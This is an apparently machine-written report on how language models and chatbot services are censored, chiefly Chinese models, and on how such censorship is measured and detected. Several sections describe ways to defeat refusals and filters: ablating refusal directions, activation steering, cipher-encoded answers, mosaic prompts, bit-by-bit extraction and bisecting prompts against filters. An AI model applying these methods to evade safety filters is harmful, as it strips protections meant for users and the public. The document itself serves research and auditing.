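# Censoring language models by editing their internal concepts, and the dual use of interpretability

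## What model censorship is and where it can be applied

Censoring a language model means making the model, or the service built around it, withhold information it could otherwise give. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek run on these models, and many people now ask them questions they once put to a search engine. The companies behind them restrict answers to keep weapons instructions from people who might use them, to limit legal risk, or because a government requires it. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid output that undermines national unity or harms the nation's image, which is why much of the research on model censorship uses Chinese models. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, have recently found internal signals that govern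 whether a model refuses. Changing these signals is a new way to censor a model, and also a way to undo censorship.

### One question, five ways of not answering it

The Chinese army violently suppressed protests in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and the Chinese government censors discussion of the crackdown. A model asked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" can withhold this information in at least five ways.

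A censored model can refuse to answer. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) studied small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger model R1. The paper's project page shows one of them answering a question about June 4, 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown, with "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." A censored model can also deflect by changing the subject or staying vague without declining. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) tested Qwen3-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a question about Tiananmen. The reply included a promise not to give false or illegal information and continued, "Let's talk about something more positive."

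The other three forms look like answers. García-Ferrero and his co-authors wrote a rubric of twelve kinds of evasion, which a second model used to grade the replies. Several of the rubric's examples concern 1989. One illustrates omission with a long, detailed account of that year's lantern displays, street parades and dumpling stalls that never mentions the protest. Another illustrates the approved-narrative answer, which gives an authority's version in place of the known facts. It describes the protest as a minor disturbance that the government handled with "remarkable restraint" and foreign media exaggerated.

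The last form is the plain false statement, which need not follow an official line. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A single wrong answer does not separate ignorance from concealment, because a model that had learned nothing about Liu might invent something similar. Asking repeatedly helps to distinguish them. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) sampled Alibaba's Qwen3 models many times on censored subjects and found that they usually gave falsehoods but occasionally answered correctly, so the models did have the information.

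The forms overlap, since an approved-narrative answer usually contains false statements, but it is important to distinguish refusals from the other forms when measuring censorship. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 English prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors. The model gave a stock positive answer about China to 97.3% of them and openly refused only 2.7%. A tester who searched the replies for "I'm sorry" would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

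### What is inside a model, and what surrounds it

A model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every question. When someone types a question, the model turns the text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the previous one. The list of numbers a layer computes is called an activation, and it varies with the text.

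Researchers can treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points for questions a model refuses tend to lie apart from the points for questions it answers, and the line from one group to the other is a direction. A direction can represent refusal, a subject, or some other property. Researchers can measure how far a new question's activation lies along a direction, or push the activation either way along it and see whether the answer changes.

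Some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can download a copy, run it privately and alter it. Most people instead use models through a company's app or programming interface (API), which sends their text to the company's computers and returns a reply. The company can run other software on the text before and after the model processes it, and the user sees only the final output.

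### Six places where a censor can act

The table goes from the earliest point in a model's life to the latest.

| Point of intervention | Who can act there | Does the restriction travel with a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer; indirectly, anyone who controls a large share of published text | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, or anyone who has the weights and moderate computing power | Yes |
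| Edits to the weights | Anyone who has the weights | Yes, with copies of the edited version |
| Activations at run time | Whoever runs the model | No |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the service | No |
| Filters | Whoever runs the service | No |

Training data is the deepest of these and the most expensive. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, note that a model cannot produce information that was absent from its training unless later training or the user's prompt supplies it. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies begin by filtering out "problematic" material and compiling lists of forbidden keywords. A state can also influence training data without changing any company's model, because developers everywhere train on public text and the state may control much of what is published in its language. *State media control influences large language models* (2026)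 includes two audits in which commercial models answered more positively about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. One would expect this gap if state media had influenced the models, but the gap alone would not prove it, since Chinese and English writing differ in many other ways.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which shape how it answers. According to Ball and Hackemann, China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This censorship is shallower than data filtering because the model learns the facts before it is trained not to give them. As a result, Qwen3 sometimes outputs them, and further training can reverse the censorship.

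Someone who holds the weights can also edit them directly, either to add censorship or to remove it. Most of the published examples on Chinese models so far reduce censorship. Casademunt and colleagues tested versions of Qwen3 from which other developers had removed the direction for refusal. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that found and removed the parameters in DeepSeek-R1 most associated with censorship.

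Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. García-Ferrero and his co-authors add a small multiple of a direction at selected layers as the model writes each word. They removed Qwen3-Next's refusals on political subjects this way, and could also induce refusals where there had been none. A company could apply steering to some customers and not to others. Cyberey and Evans imagine a vendor that steers towards refusal for underage users and towards compliance for business clients. A downloaded copy of the model would not include the steering unless someone had first written the same change into the weights.

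Changing the system prompt takes even less work. This is a block of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the company places before the conversation and can change with a text editor. But the method is imprecise. Ball and Hackemann give the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Changes apparently made through the system prompt brought its answers closer to Musk's views, but an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led it to praise Hitler.

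Finally, filters are separate components that check prompts or answers and block some of them. The same *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping before a refusal replaced it. When Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) sent 646 sensitive prompts to DeepSeek's API for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, it returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" for four of them and a blank reply for eight more.

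Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that whether a restriction travels "depends on where it lives". A restriction on the company's servers binds only that company's users, while one in the weights remains wherever the weights are used, including in products whose makers and users may not know it is there.

It can be hard to tell whether censorship comes from a model's weights or from the service around them. The evidence on DeepSeek-R1 seems at first to conflict. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in copies run privately, without a company server. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics and found that R1 deviated from other companies' models, but that the copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Probably both layers censor. Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts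 that R1 censors, so their collection shows that the weights contain restrictions but not how often ordinary questions trigger them. Small differences in hosting may matter too. Cyberey and Evans noticed that the R1-derived models often skip their usual written reasoning on sensitive subjects, and that DeepSeek advises operators to start each reply in a way that forces the reasoning. A host that follows this advice might see less censorship from identical weights.

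### Safety and censorship

A model that declines to explain how to build a bomb may be doing the same thing internally as one that declines to discuss Tiananmen. Developers use the same training methods for both, and Cyberey and Evans argue that the objective is also the same: to stop outputs that go against the preferences of whoever trained the model. Whether people call the result safety or censorship depends on whether they approve of the restriction.

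Several researchers have proposed more precise definitions. Pan and Xu reserve "censorship" for restrictions that a government forces companies to carry out. This suits a study of Chinese regulation, but it excludes companies that hide information for their own reasons, and it requires knowing why a restriction exists. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) defines censorship as the politically motivated subset of refusals, which leaves out omission and selective framing, the methods R1 mostly uses. Naseh and colleagues call censorship "global" if the leading models all refuse and "local" if only one does. This definition is testable. They found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused around 83% of an existing set of prompts on Chinese political subjects, so a study that counted every refusal in the set as Chinese censorship would have greatly overestimated it. But under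 this definition, a local restriction becomes global once enough companies copy it, even though the person asking still doesn't get the information.

In this report, "censorship" means any withholding of information by a model or the service that provides it, regardless of who arranged it or why. Withholding bomb recipes counts. The term doesn't imply that a restriction is justified or unjustified, and the techniques work the same way in either case.

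A tester can sometimes detect the motive from a model's responses. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will assist with influence operations, found that Chinese models complied less than most Western ones. To check whether this meant they were safer, the test added 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. Ten of nineteen models treated these much like any other political topic. Claude Opus 5, from the American company Anthropic, complied with 83% of them and 70% of the harmless comparison claims, so its caution was about politics in general. For two Chinese companies, part of the apparent safety was avoidance of China as a subject.

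### Effectiveness and detectability

The rest of this report is about whether suppressing a subject inside the model censors more effectively than filtering the model's answers, and whether such suppression is harder to detect.

Effectiveness depends on how many people the restriction keeps from the information, and how many answers it blocks that the censor didn't mean to suppress. The number of people matters more than whether a determined expert can get through. Liu and colleagues draw here on the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who showed that censorship can work by friction, since a little extra effort puts off most people even when a way round exists. A restriction that a programmer could strip from the weights in an afternoon may still work on nearly everyone who uses the app. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses the term "collateral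 censorship" for the suppression of lawful and useful speech by companies that fear liability. Its example is the Wikipedia page on the "Weinstein effect", which lists people accused of sexual harassment or assault. Some censors will hardly mind suppressing such speech, because a company that is penalized for every forbidden answer but not for needless refusals has good reason to block too much.

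An ordinary user notices a refusal, but would notice an omission or an approved-narrative answer only if they already knew the facts, in which case they probably would not have asked. Such censorship is not confined to Chinese models or to politics. When *Longitudinal Monitoring* asked models to repeat a text, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes returned it with the problematic parts removed.

An outside tester can learn more by putting the same questions to many models, or to the same model on different hosts. This is difficult partly because access is limited. Liu and colleagues observe that researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, whereas only the user who asked sees a model's refusal, so a tester has to guess in advance which questions to try. If a company keeps its model's weights private, a tester who finds something missing usually cannot tell whether the model or a filter removed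 it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had this problem with Alibaba's Qwen3 Max. Server errors on sensitive prompts suggested a filter, but the study reached its models only through cloud services and could not fully separate the filter's effects from the model's.

An inspector with the weights can look for signs of special treatment without reading any answers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) took the version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from before fine-tuning and trained it until its activations matched those of the finished model on harmless text. The two models' activations then also matched on other subjects, but stayed far apart on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure found no such gap in Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta. An inspector can learn from such a result which subjects the developer's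 later training treated differently, but not what the model would otherwise have answered, or who wanted the difference and why.

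## Filters on prompts and answers

Because a filter deals only with text, its job is easy to define. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, write it as a function. The censor chooses a set P of permitted texts. The filter f passes a text x if it belongs to P, and otherwise puts a permitted text x′ in its place, such as "I am unable to answer":

f(x) = x if x ∈ P; otherwise f(x) = x′, where x′ ∈ P.

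The censor can define P by wording (no text may contain a word from this list) or by meaning (no text may explain how to break the law). A computer can check wording exactly, but checking meaning takes judgement, and a filter has to do it in a fraction of a second.

### Keyword lists, classifiers and withdrawn answers

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has studied such lists in Chinese apps for years, and its *Missing Links* (2023) explains how the rules work on the messaging service WeChat. Each rule is a set of keywords, and WeChat blocks any message that contains all of them, in any order. A rule made up of "Xi", "Jinping" and "gif" blocks "gif of Xi Jinping" but not "Xi gif". It also blocks the meaningless "Xi Jinpingif", because the software matches strings of letters regardless of where words begin and end.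 This causes odd mistakes. The microblogging site Weibo restricted searches for "potato" because the first three letters are a slang word for marijuana. A journalist who noticed the restriction in 2022 connected it with "little potato", a Chinese nickname for Justin Trudeau.

A classifier is a machine learning model that sorts text into categories. It typically gives each text a score, and the operator blocks everything above a chosen threshold. A classifier can catch a paraphrase that contains no listed word, but lowering the threshold to catch more forbidden text also blocks more harmless text. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) points out that a filter must decide quickly, after a fairly shallow analysis, while the model behind it can reason at length. Keyword lists are easier to keep current than classifiers, since an operator can add a name within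 minutes of a scandal. As of 2023, Citizen Lab had not seen a machine learning system carry out political censorship in real time, and suspected that such a system would make too many mistakes and fall behind the news.

Chatbots seem to use the older method too. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, Doubao and Baidu's chatbot. In their slides, they suggest that these companies add filters because refusals learned in training may not be reliable enough for strict information control, and because Chinese internet companies already have years of practice at blocking. According to Conference Intel's summary of the talk (2026), the team intercepted the traffic between the apps and the companies' servers and found filters on the prompt, on the results of web searches, and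 on the answer. Lantern, a project that helps people get round internet censorship, reports from the same paper that every blocked prompt contained a combination of keywords that set off the filter by itself, so the prompt filters were matching words rather than judging meaning.

Filtering the answer is harder because chatbots display text while the model is still writing. An operator can hold the answer back until the filter has read all of it, which keeps users waiting, or check the text as it appears and remove it if the filter finds banned content. Digital Trends saw DeepSeek begin a long answer, stop midway and show a stock error message. According to Lantern, all five services sent at least part of a blocked answer to the user's machine. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the blocked answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones, and Baidu's chatbot sent the whole answer while the browser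 displayed only a word or two.

Answer filters are also inconsistent. Lantern reports what happened when each query was repeated five times. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked exactly the same prompts every time, but of 349 queries that led to a blocked answer at least once, only 29 did so all five times. This is probably because the prompt stays the same while the model words its answer differently on each attempt. A user whose answer is blocked can often get one by repeating the query.

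### What China requires of providers

China's 2023 rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They make the provider responsible for what its service generates, as if it had produced the content itself. A provider that discovers illegal content must delete it and stop generating and transmitting it, which calls for filtering. The provider must also correct the model by means such as further training, and report the matter to the authorities.

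The Measures do not say how much filtering is enough. The cybersecurity committee of China's standards body, known as TC260, supplied figures in a technical document numbered TC260-003. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) tells companies to assess themselves against it and submit the report when they register a service with the regulator. At least three people in positions of responsibility must sign an assessment done in-house, though one person may fill two of the roles. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025. Alibaba's cloud company and DeepSeek were among the organizations that drafted it. The English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) has largely the same figures:

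| Item | Minimum size | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | At least 200 for each of 8 political and public-order risks and 100 for each of 9 kinds of discrimination; weekly updates |
| Questions to test generated content | 2,000 | Covers 31 risks; of at least 1,000 sampled answers, 90% or more must be acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Of at least 300 sampled, the model must refuse 95% or more |
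| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Of at least 300 sampled, the model may refuse no more than 5% |

The 2024 document sets the refusal thresholds in its main text, as requirements a provider "shall" meet. The 2025 standard moves them to an appendix marked "for reference" but keeps the 90% requirement in the main text. The "T" in its number means it is recommended rather than mandatory. But its stated purpose is to support the registration and testing of services that can shape public opinion, so a company that wants approval has good reason to comply.

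Neither document lists the keywords. The minimums for the separate risks total 2,500, so each company decides what the other 7,500 or more keywords cover.

The bank of questions that a model should answer matters as much as the bank it should refuse. It must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". A company could not pass by blocking every prompt that mentions the Communist Party, because it would refuse far more than the permitted 5% of these questions. But it can't let the model answer freely either. An answer that follows the approved narrative satisfies both tests, and the 2024 document comes close to requiring one, since providers must check what users type "so as to guide the model to generate positive" content. A prompt filter used this way is meant to change the answer, not block it. The limits still allow many needless refusals. If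 users asked twenty permitted questions on these subjects for every forbidden one, a service exactly at both limits would refuse about as many permitted questions as forbidden ones.

A company can't meet the standard with filters alone. The 90% requirement applies to "model-generated content", which the Standardization Administration of China defines as what the model outputs before any other processing. A model that wrote freely about 1989 would fail questions on the subject even if it sat behind a perfect filter. This helps explain why censorship is found in the weights of models that Chinese companies give away, where the company can't control what software people put around them.

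Filters are also compulsory. Providers must check prompts with "keywords, classification models, and other means" and act against users who keep entering forbidden material. In 2024 TC260 told providers to take measures such as suspending service after three such inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets the provider choose the number but requires it to announce the rule to users. The standard also requires models that run on a phone or other device to come with a module that checks generated text against a keyword library, updates the library when the device is online, and keeps logs. A filter can therefore ship with a product, but someone who extracts the weights and runs them in other software can avoid it.

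The legal duty applies only in mainland China, but the filters also operate outside it. Lantern reports that Ablove and colleagues tested the five services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 and found the same blocking as inside China.

### How filters give themselves away

A language model can only write text, so when a service returns an error code instead, other software must have produced it. Alibaba's Qwen platform automatically screens prompts, system messages, conversation history and generated text, according to Qianwen's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities*. Alibaba Cloud's error list includes separate messages for "inappropriate content" in the input and in the output, with a note in Chinese that the company's "green net" has intercepted it. From these messages, a developer can tell whether a filter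 blocked the input or the output.

Testers sometimes discard this information. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, for example, puts error codes in the same category as replies like "Let's change the subject". A better test is to send the same prompt to a downloaded copy of the model. If the copy answers a prompt that the service doesn't, the restriction is probably in the service, as long as the company is running the weights it published. The copy's answer may still not be honest. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes a user who ran DeepSeek's model locally and got official propaganda.

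Repeated testing can reveal what a filter reacts to, even when the error message doesn't identify it. Potash (2026) discovered this by accident in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, an experiment unrelated to censorship. Models played a guessing game over as many as 1,024 opening paragraphs from randomly chosen English Wikipedia articles. Two Chinese companies' services rejected the longest prompts, Moonshot's as "high risk" and Z.ai's for "potentially unsafe or sensitive content". Neither error message identified the offending passage in a prompt of about 126,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read).

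Potash found the passages by splitting the prompt in two, sending each half, keeping the half that the service blocked, and splitting again. The search on Moonshot took 105 requests and found three paragraphs, one on a class of Taiwanese navy frigates, one on an intellectual whom the Communist Party purged in the 1950s, and one on Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom Chinese authorities detained in 2019. Z.ai also blocked the paragraph on Cheng. The search there stopped once removing that paragraph let the prompt through, so it doesn't show whether Z.ai would have blocked the other two.

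Halving works badly if the filter is inconsistent, since one wrong "pass" sends the search into the wrong half. Moonshot's filter let one prompt through twice, then later blocked it ten times in a row. Potash therefore accepted a block after one try but a pass only after three in a row. Ablove and colleagues, by contrast, found that prompt blocking on Moonshot's Kimi was perfectly consistent. Potash's prompts were much longer, and Moonshot may have changed its filter in the meantime.

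Finding the paragraph does not show why it was rejected. The paragraph about Cheng contains the words "soliciting prostitutes", a charge he denies, and Z.ai accepted the text once Potash deleted that sentence. But the sentence also described his detention, so either the mention of prostitution or the detention could have triggered the rejection. The other two paragraphs have no such nonpolitical explanation.

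At Moonshot's rate of three blocked paragraphs in 1,024, a random collection of 100 such paragraphs would contain a blocked one about a quarter of the time, and one is enough to block a whole request. Someone who asks a model to summarize a long document can get no summary because of a sentence they had no interest in.

Citizen Lab had solved a harder version of the same problem on search engines, where a censored search may return nothing, just like a search with no matches. The researchers wrote queries that would always return results unless a filter blocked them. On Bing, they searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the suspect text. Since pages containing "microsoft" exist, an empty result meant that the suspect text had triggered a rule. Further queries then identified the keywords responsible. The researchers found more than 60,000 rules on eight platforms this way. Bing,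 the only one of the eight with a non-Chinese owner, had fewer rules than its competitor Baidu, but its political rules were broader and affected more results.

When an app stores its keyword list on the user's device, researchers can copy it. Citizen Lab's *Harmonized Histories?* (2016) did this with three live-streaming apps, whose lists contained 19,464 different keywords in total, according to the Open Technology Fund. Citizen Lab's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017) covers more than 180,000 keywords from over 200 games. Game companies had to submit their lists to regulators, but only a shared publisher or developer consistently predicted that two games would have similar lists. The live-streaming lists also included the names of competitors. The state evidently let companies choose many of the keywords, and the new AI standard continues this arrangement by setting minimum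 list sizes without specifying the words. Its rule for models that run on users' devices may also give researchers more lists to extract.

Filters of this kind also exist outside China. Around the start of December 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not print the name "David Mayer". It began an answer, stopped at the name, and showed an error message. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and removed the block. A few other names still stopped the chatbot. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom it had invented an accusation of sexual harassment. Developers could get the names from the same models through OpenAI's API, so the restriction was in the ChatGPT service, not in the models'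 weights.

The block was so crude that ordinary users found it within days, and it affected everyone who shared a blocked name. The error message didn't include a reason, so people came up with conspiracy theories until OpenAI explained the block. If OpenAI had instead altered the model to avoid the name smoothly, far fewer people would have noticed.

### Why no filter on meaning can be complete

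Better engineering can fix a mistake like the one over David Mayer, but Glukhov and colleagues argue, for three reasons, that other failures will remain however good the filter gets.

Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, shows that no general procedure can always decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can correctly sort every program into harmful and harmless. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but people who write virus scanners know the practical difficulty well. The theorem has little bearing on political censorship, where the forbidden text is usually an ordinary account of events.

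The next argument does apply there. Suppose a user tells the model to write its answer in a code that the user can reverse. An encrypted account of the Tiananmen crackdown gives the user the same information as a plain one, so a filter on meaning ought to block both. But the filter has no access to the code. For any permitted text x and any forbidden text y, some code turns y into x, so any permitted text could be an encrypted forbidden one. A filter that treated a text and all its possible encryptions alike would have to permit everything or nothing. In symbols, if Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to length n, then the set P of permitted texts can only be Σⁿ or the empty set.

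The proof is valid, but it sets a demanding standard, since the filter must reject any text that some user could conceivably decode. A user could design a code that turns a particular account of 1989 into a particular weather report only if they already had the account. A real user would choose a general cipher in advance, and the result would usually look like gibberish, which an operator could block with little effect on other users. The proof also assumes that the model can apply the cipher without errors. Glukhov and colleagues conceded in 2023 that models often could not, but they expected tools for running programs to solve this problem, and chatbots now commonly have such tools.

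Their last argument concerns a method that needs no code, which they call a mosaic prompt. A forbidden text w consists of permitted parts e₁, e₂, … eₙ and a structure S that joins them, so that w = S(e₁, e₂, … eₙ). The user asks for each part in a separate conversation and then puts them together. Their example is malicious software made from individually harmless functions. For a historical text, a user might ask when the reformist leader Hu Yaobang died, where students gathered to mourn him, when Beijing came under martial law, and which foreign governments imposed sanctions on China that summer. There is no good reason for a filter that checks one question at a time to block most of these.

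Even if a filter permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", a user can still ask for a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions, which is impractical by hand but feasible with a script. To rule this out, a filter would have to return the same answer every time.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the user knows the structure of what they are asking for. A programmer who wants malicious software may well know which parts it needs, but someone who has never heard of the crackdown does not know there is anything to assemble. The method is therefore a much bigger problem for safety filters, which have to stop a few determined people, than for political censorship, which can succeed by keeping most people from ever asking. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should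 treat the matter as a security problem and manage the risk with measures such as access controls and user monitoring. China's suspension rule is one such measure, since it tracks a user across a whole day, but it counts only forbidden inputs, so it misses a careful mosaic, which contains none.

### How far the argument reaches inside the model

Glukhov and colleagues considered only censorship of inputs and outputs. They set aside methods that use a model's internal representations, but noted that guarantees for these could also be hard to establish. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) also covers only external filters. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it constructs models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it concludes that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make it safe. Although the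 result concerns specially constructed models, it suggests examining a model's internals.

The argument from codes is much weaker against a censor who works inside the model. A filter can check only the disguised answer, but the model presumably has to work out the answer before disguising it. A censor who reads or changes the activations at that stage can act on the subject itself, whatever form the output takes. The censor can also use the model's own processing, which is deeper than a quick external filter's. If the censor has really erased the subject from the weights, there is no answer left to encode. These methods can still fail, because a direction that researchers found with plainly worded questions might not activate on a question in cipher, or on one that describes an event without naming it.

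Mosaic prompts, on the other hand, work much as before. A model steered away from the crackdown still has to answer questions about Hu Yaobang and martial law, unless the censor restricts those topics too and loses a good part of modern Chinese history. Operators of filters face the same choice. Even complete erasure leaves related facts in place, and a capable model may help the user infer the missing part from them.

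Erasure also misses some requests that filters catch because, as Ball and Hackemann observed, a user can supply the missing information in the prompt. Someone who pastes in an article about 1989 can still have it summarized, translated and explained by a model from which the subject has been erased. A keyword filter would block that request, as Moonshot's did with a paragraph about frigates. A censor who wants to cover the requests that each method misses needs both.

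## What trained-in censorship withholds, as measured

A restriction that a model learned in training shows only in what the model writes, whereas a filter may return an error code. Researchers measure it by asking many questions and sorting the answers. Their results depend a good deal on which questions they ask and what they count as withholding.

### Questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, from Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese-language site in 2015. They asked each model every question 100 times, in separate conversations, and measured refusals, answer length and accuracy. An answer counted as "completely inaccurate"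 if it missed the key facts. For a question about Gao Yu, for example, the key facts were that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her.

When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, so ordinary error could account for up to nearly half of DeepSeek's figure. BaiChuan's rate was only 8%, but it had refused most of the questions.

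Some of the inaccurate answers were made up, like the one about Liu Xiaobo, and others disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist, and added that everyone should obey the law. Another described how the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

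A Chinese model might refuse more than an American one because it is less capable, or because its training data lack the facts. Pan and Xu tested capability with 30 questions on subjects that people in China can discuss fairly openly, or on which the official account is widely available. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, so lower general capability can't explain the gap. To test whether the training data were responsible, they repeated the questions in English. Models refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If facts missing from Chinese-language text were the main cause, switching to English should have reduced refusals more.

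ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one of them released before China's 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules having caused the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference, and one model is weak evidence.

Most of the models in the study date from 2023. Pan and Xu reached them through APIs, so filters may have contributed to the results. Their measures also miss some censorship. They detected refusals with a list of stock phrases and a length limit, and their accuracy test would pass an answer that repeated the approved narrative if it included the key facts, such as one saying that the authorities had arrested the journalist Gao Yu for good reason. But some refusals had nothing to do with dissent. DeepSeek would not give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription near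 it praises Mao Zedong.

In September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published a newer benchmark that measures how a model answers as well as whether it answers. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) describes the results. The benchmark put 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xinjiang to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Aleph Alpha's scoring system classified only 17% to 41% of their responses as balanced. The rest were official doctrine, deflections or refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused to answer about two thirds of the questions.

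Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers to 70% of the same questions, and the French model Mistral Small to 92%. Censorship by Beijing probably doesn't explain Claude's other 30%, so part of the Chinese models' shortfall may come from caution or from a demanding standard for balance. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, which gives it a commercial reason to stress the faults of Chinese competitors. But the gap between 41% and 70% is large, and Aleph Alpha published its method and sample answers, so others can check them.

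The Chinese government's official line also appeared in answers to benchmark questions that weren't about China. When asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced account but ended by defending China's way of governing the internet. Most of the answer could have seemed accurate even to a reader who knew the facts about censorship in the United States.

### The same request about different countries

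A high refusal rate could mean that a model is politically restricted or just cautious. Liu and colleagues tried to tell these apart with controlled comparisons on ten models. Four were American, four were Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), and two were small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

Their first hypothesis, H1, was that the Chinese models' extra refusals would be concentrated in political requests. They matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity, on subjects such as hacking and harassment, and calculated

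(C_political − C_other) − (A_political − A_other),

where C and A are the refusal rates of the Chinese and American models. The result was 18.4 percentage points, in the direction they expected. But there are 70 ways to label four of eight models "Chinese", and about a quarter of them give a difference at least this large (p = 0.243). When Liu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference vanished.

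H1 therefore has little support, but the test was an odd way to measure political censorship. Its political requests were for help with things like rigging elections, staging coups and persecuting minorities, and a model can conceal the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown without being unusually reluctant to help with those.

The test of H2 was much better controlled. Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests in which an ordinary citizen wants help with lawful, peaceful political activity, on subjects such as the minimum wage or rules for online speech. Each request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and invented towns, that were identical except for the names of two cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused the English requests. Its last two columns average over all three settings.

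| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented towns | Organizing others | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

The Chinese models refused 86% of requests about China but only 24% of the same requests about other countries, a gap that general caution can't explain. Kimi gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it withheld the plan and pointed the user to official channels.

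H3 comes from research on Chinese social media by the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove posts that could bring people together for collective action. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Chinese models, which refused 32.6% of requests to research or write something alone and 59.7% of requests to organize other people. Even when the activity supported the government, the rate rose from 23.6% to 53.7%. Overall, organizing added 27 percentage points to the refusal rate, while opposing the government rather than supporting it added 15. For harmless community events, such as a charity book drive, organizing added only 8 points.

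H4 predicted that the models, unlike the human censors, would refuse mere criticism. They refused 42% of the requests that opposed a government without mobilizing anyone. This figure averages over all three settings, so the rate for criticism of China's own government is presumably higher. The models could distinguish criticism from mobilization. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi recognized criticism as non-mobilizing 95.2% of the time.

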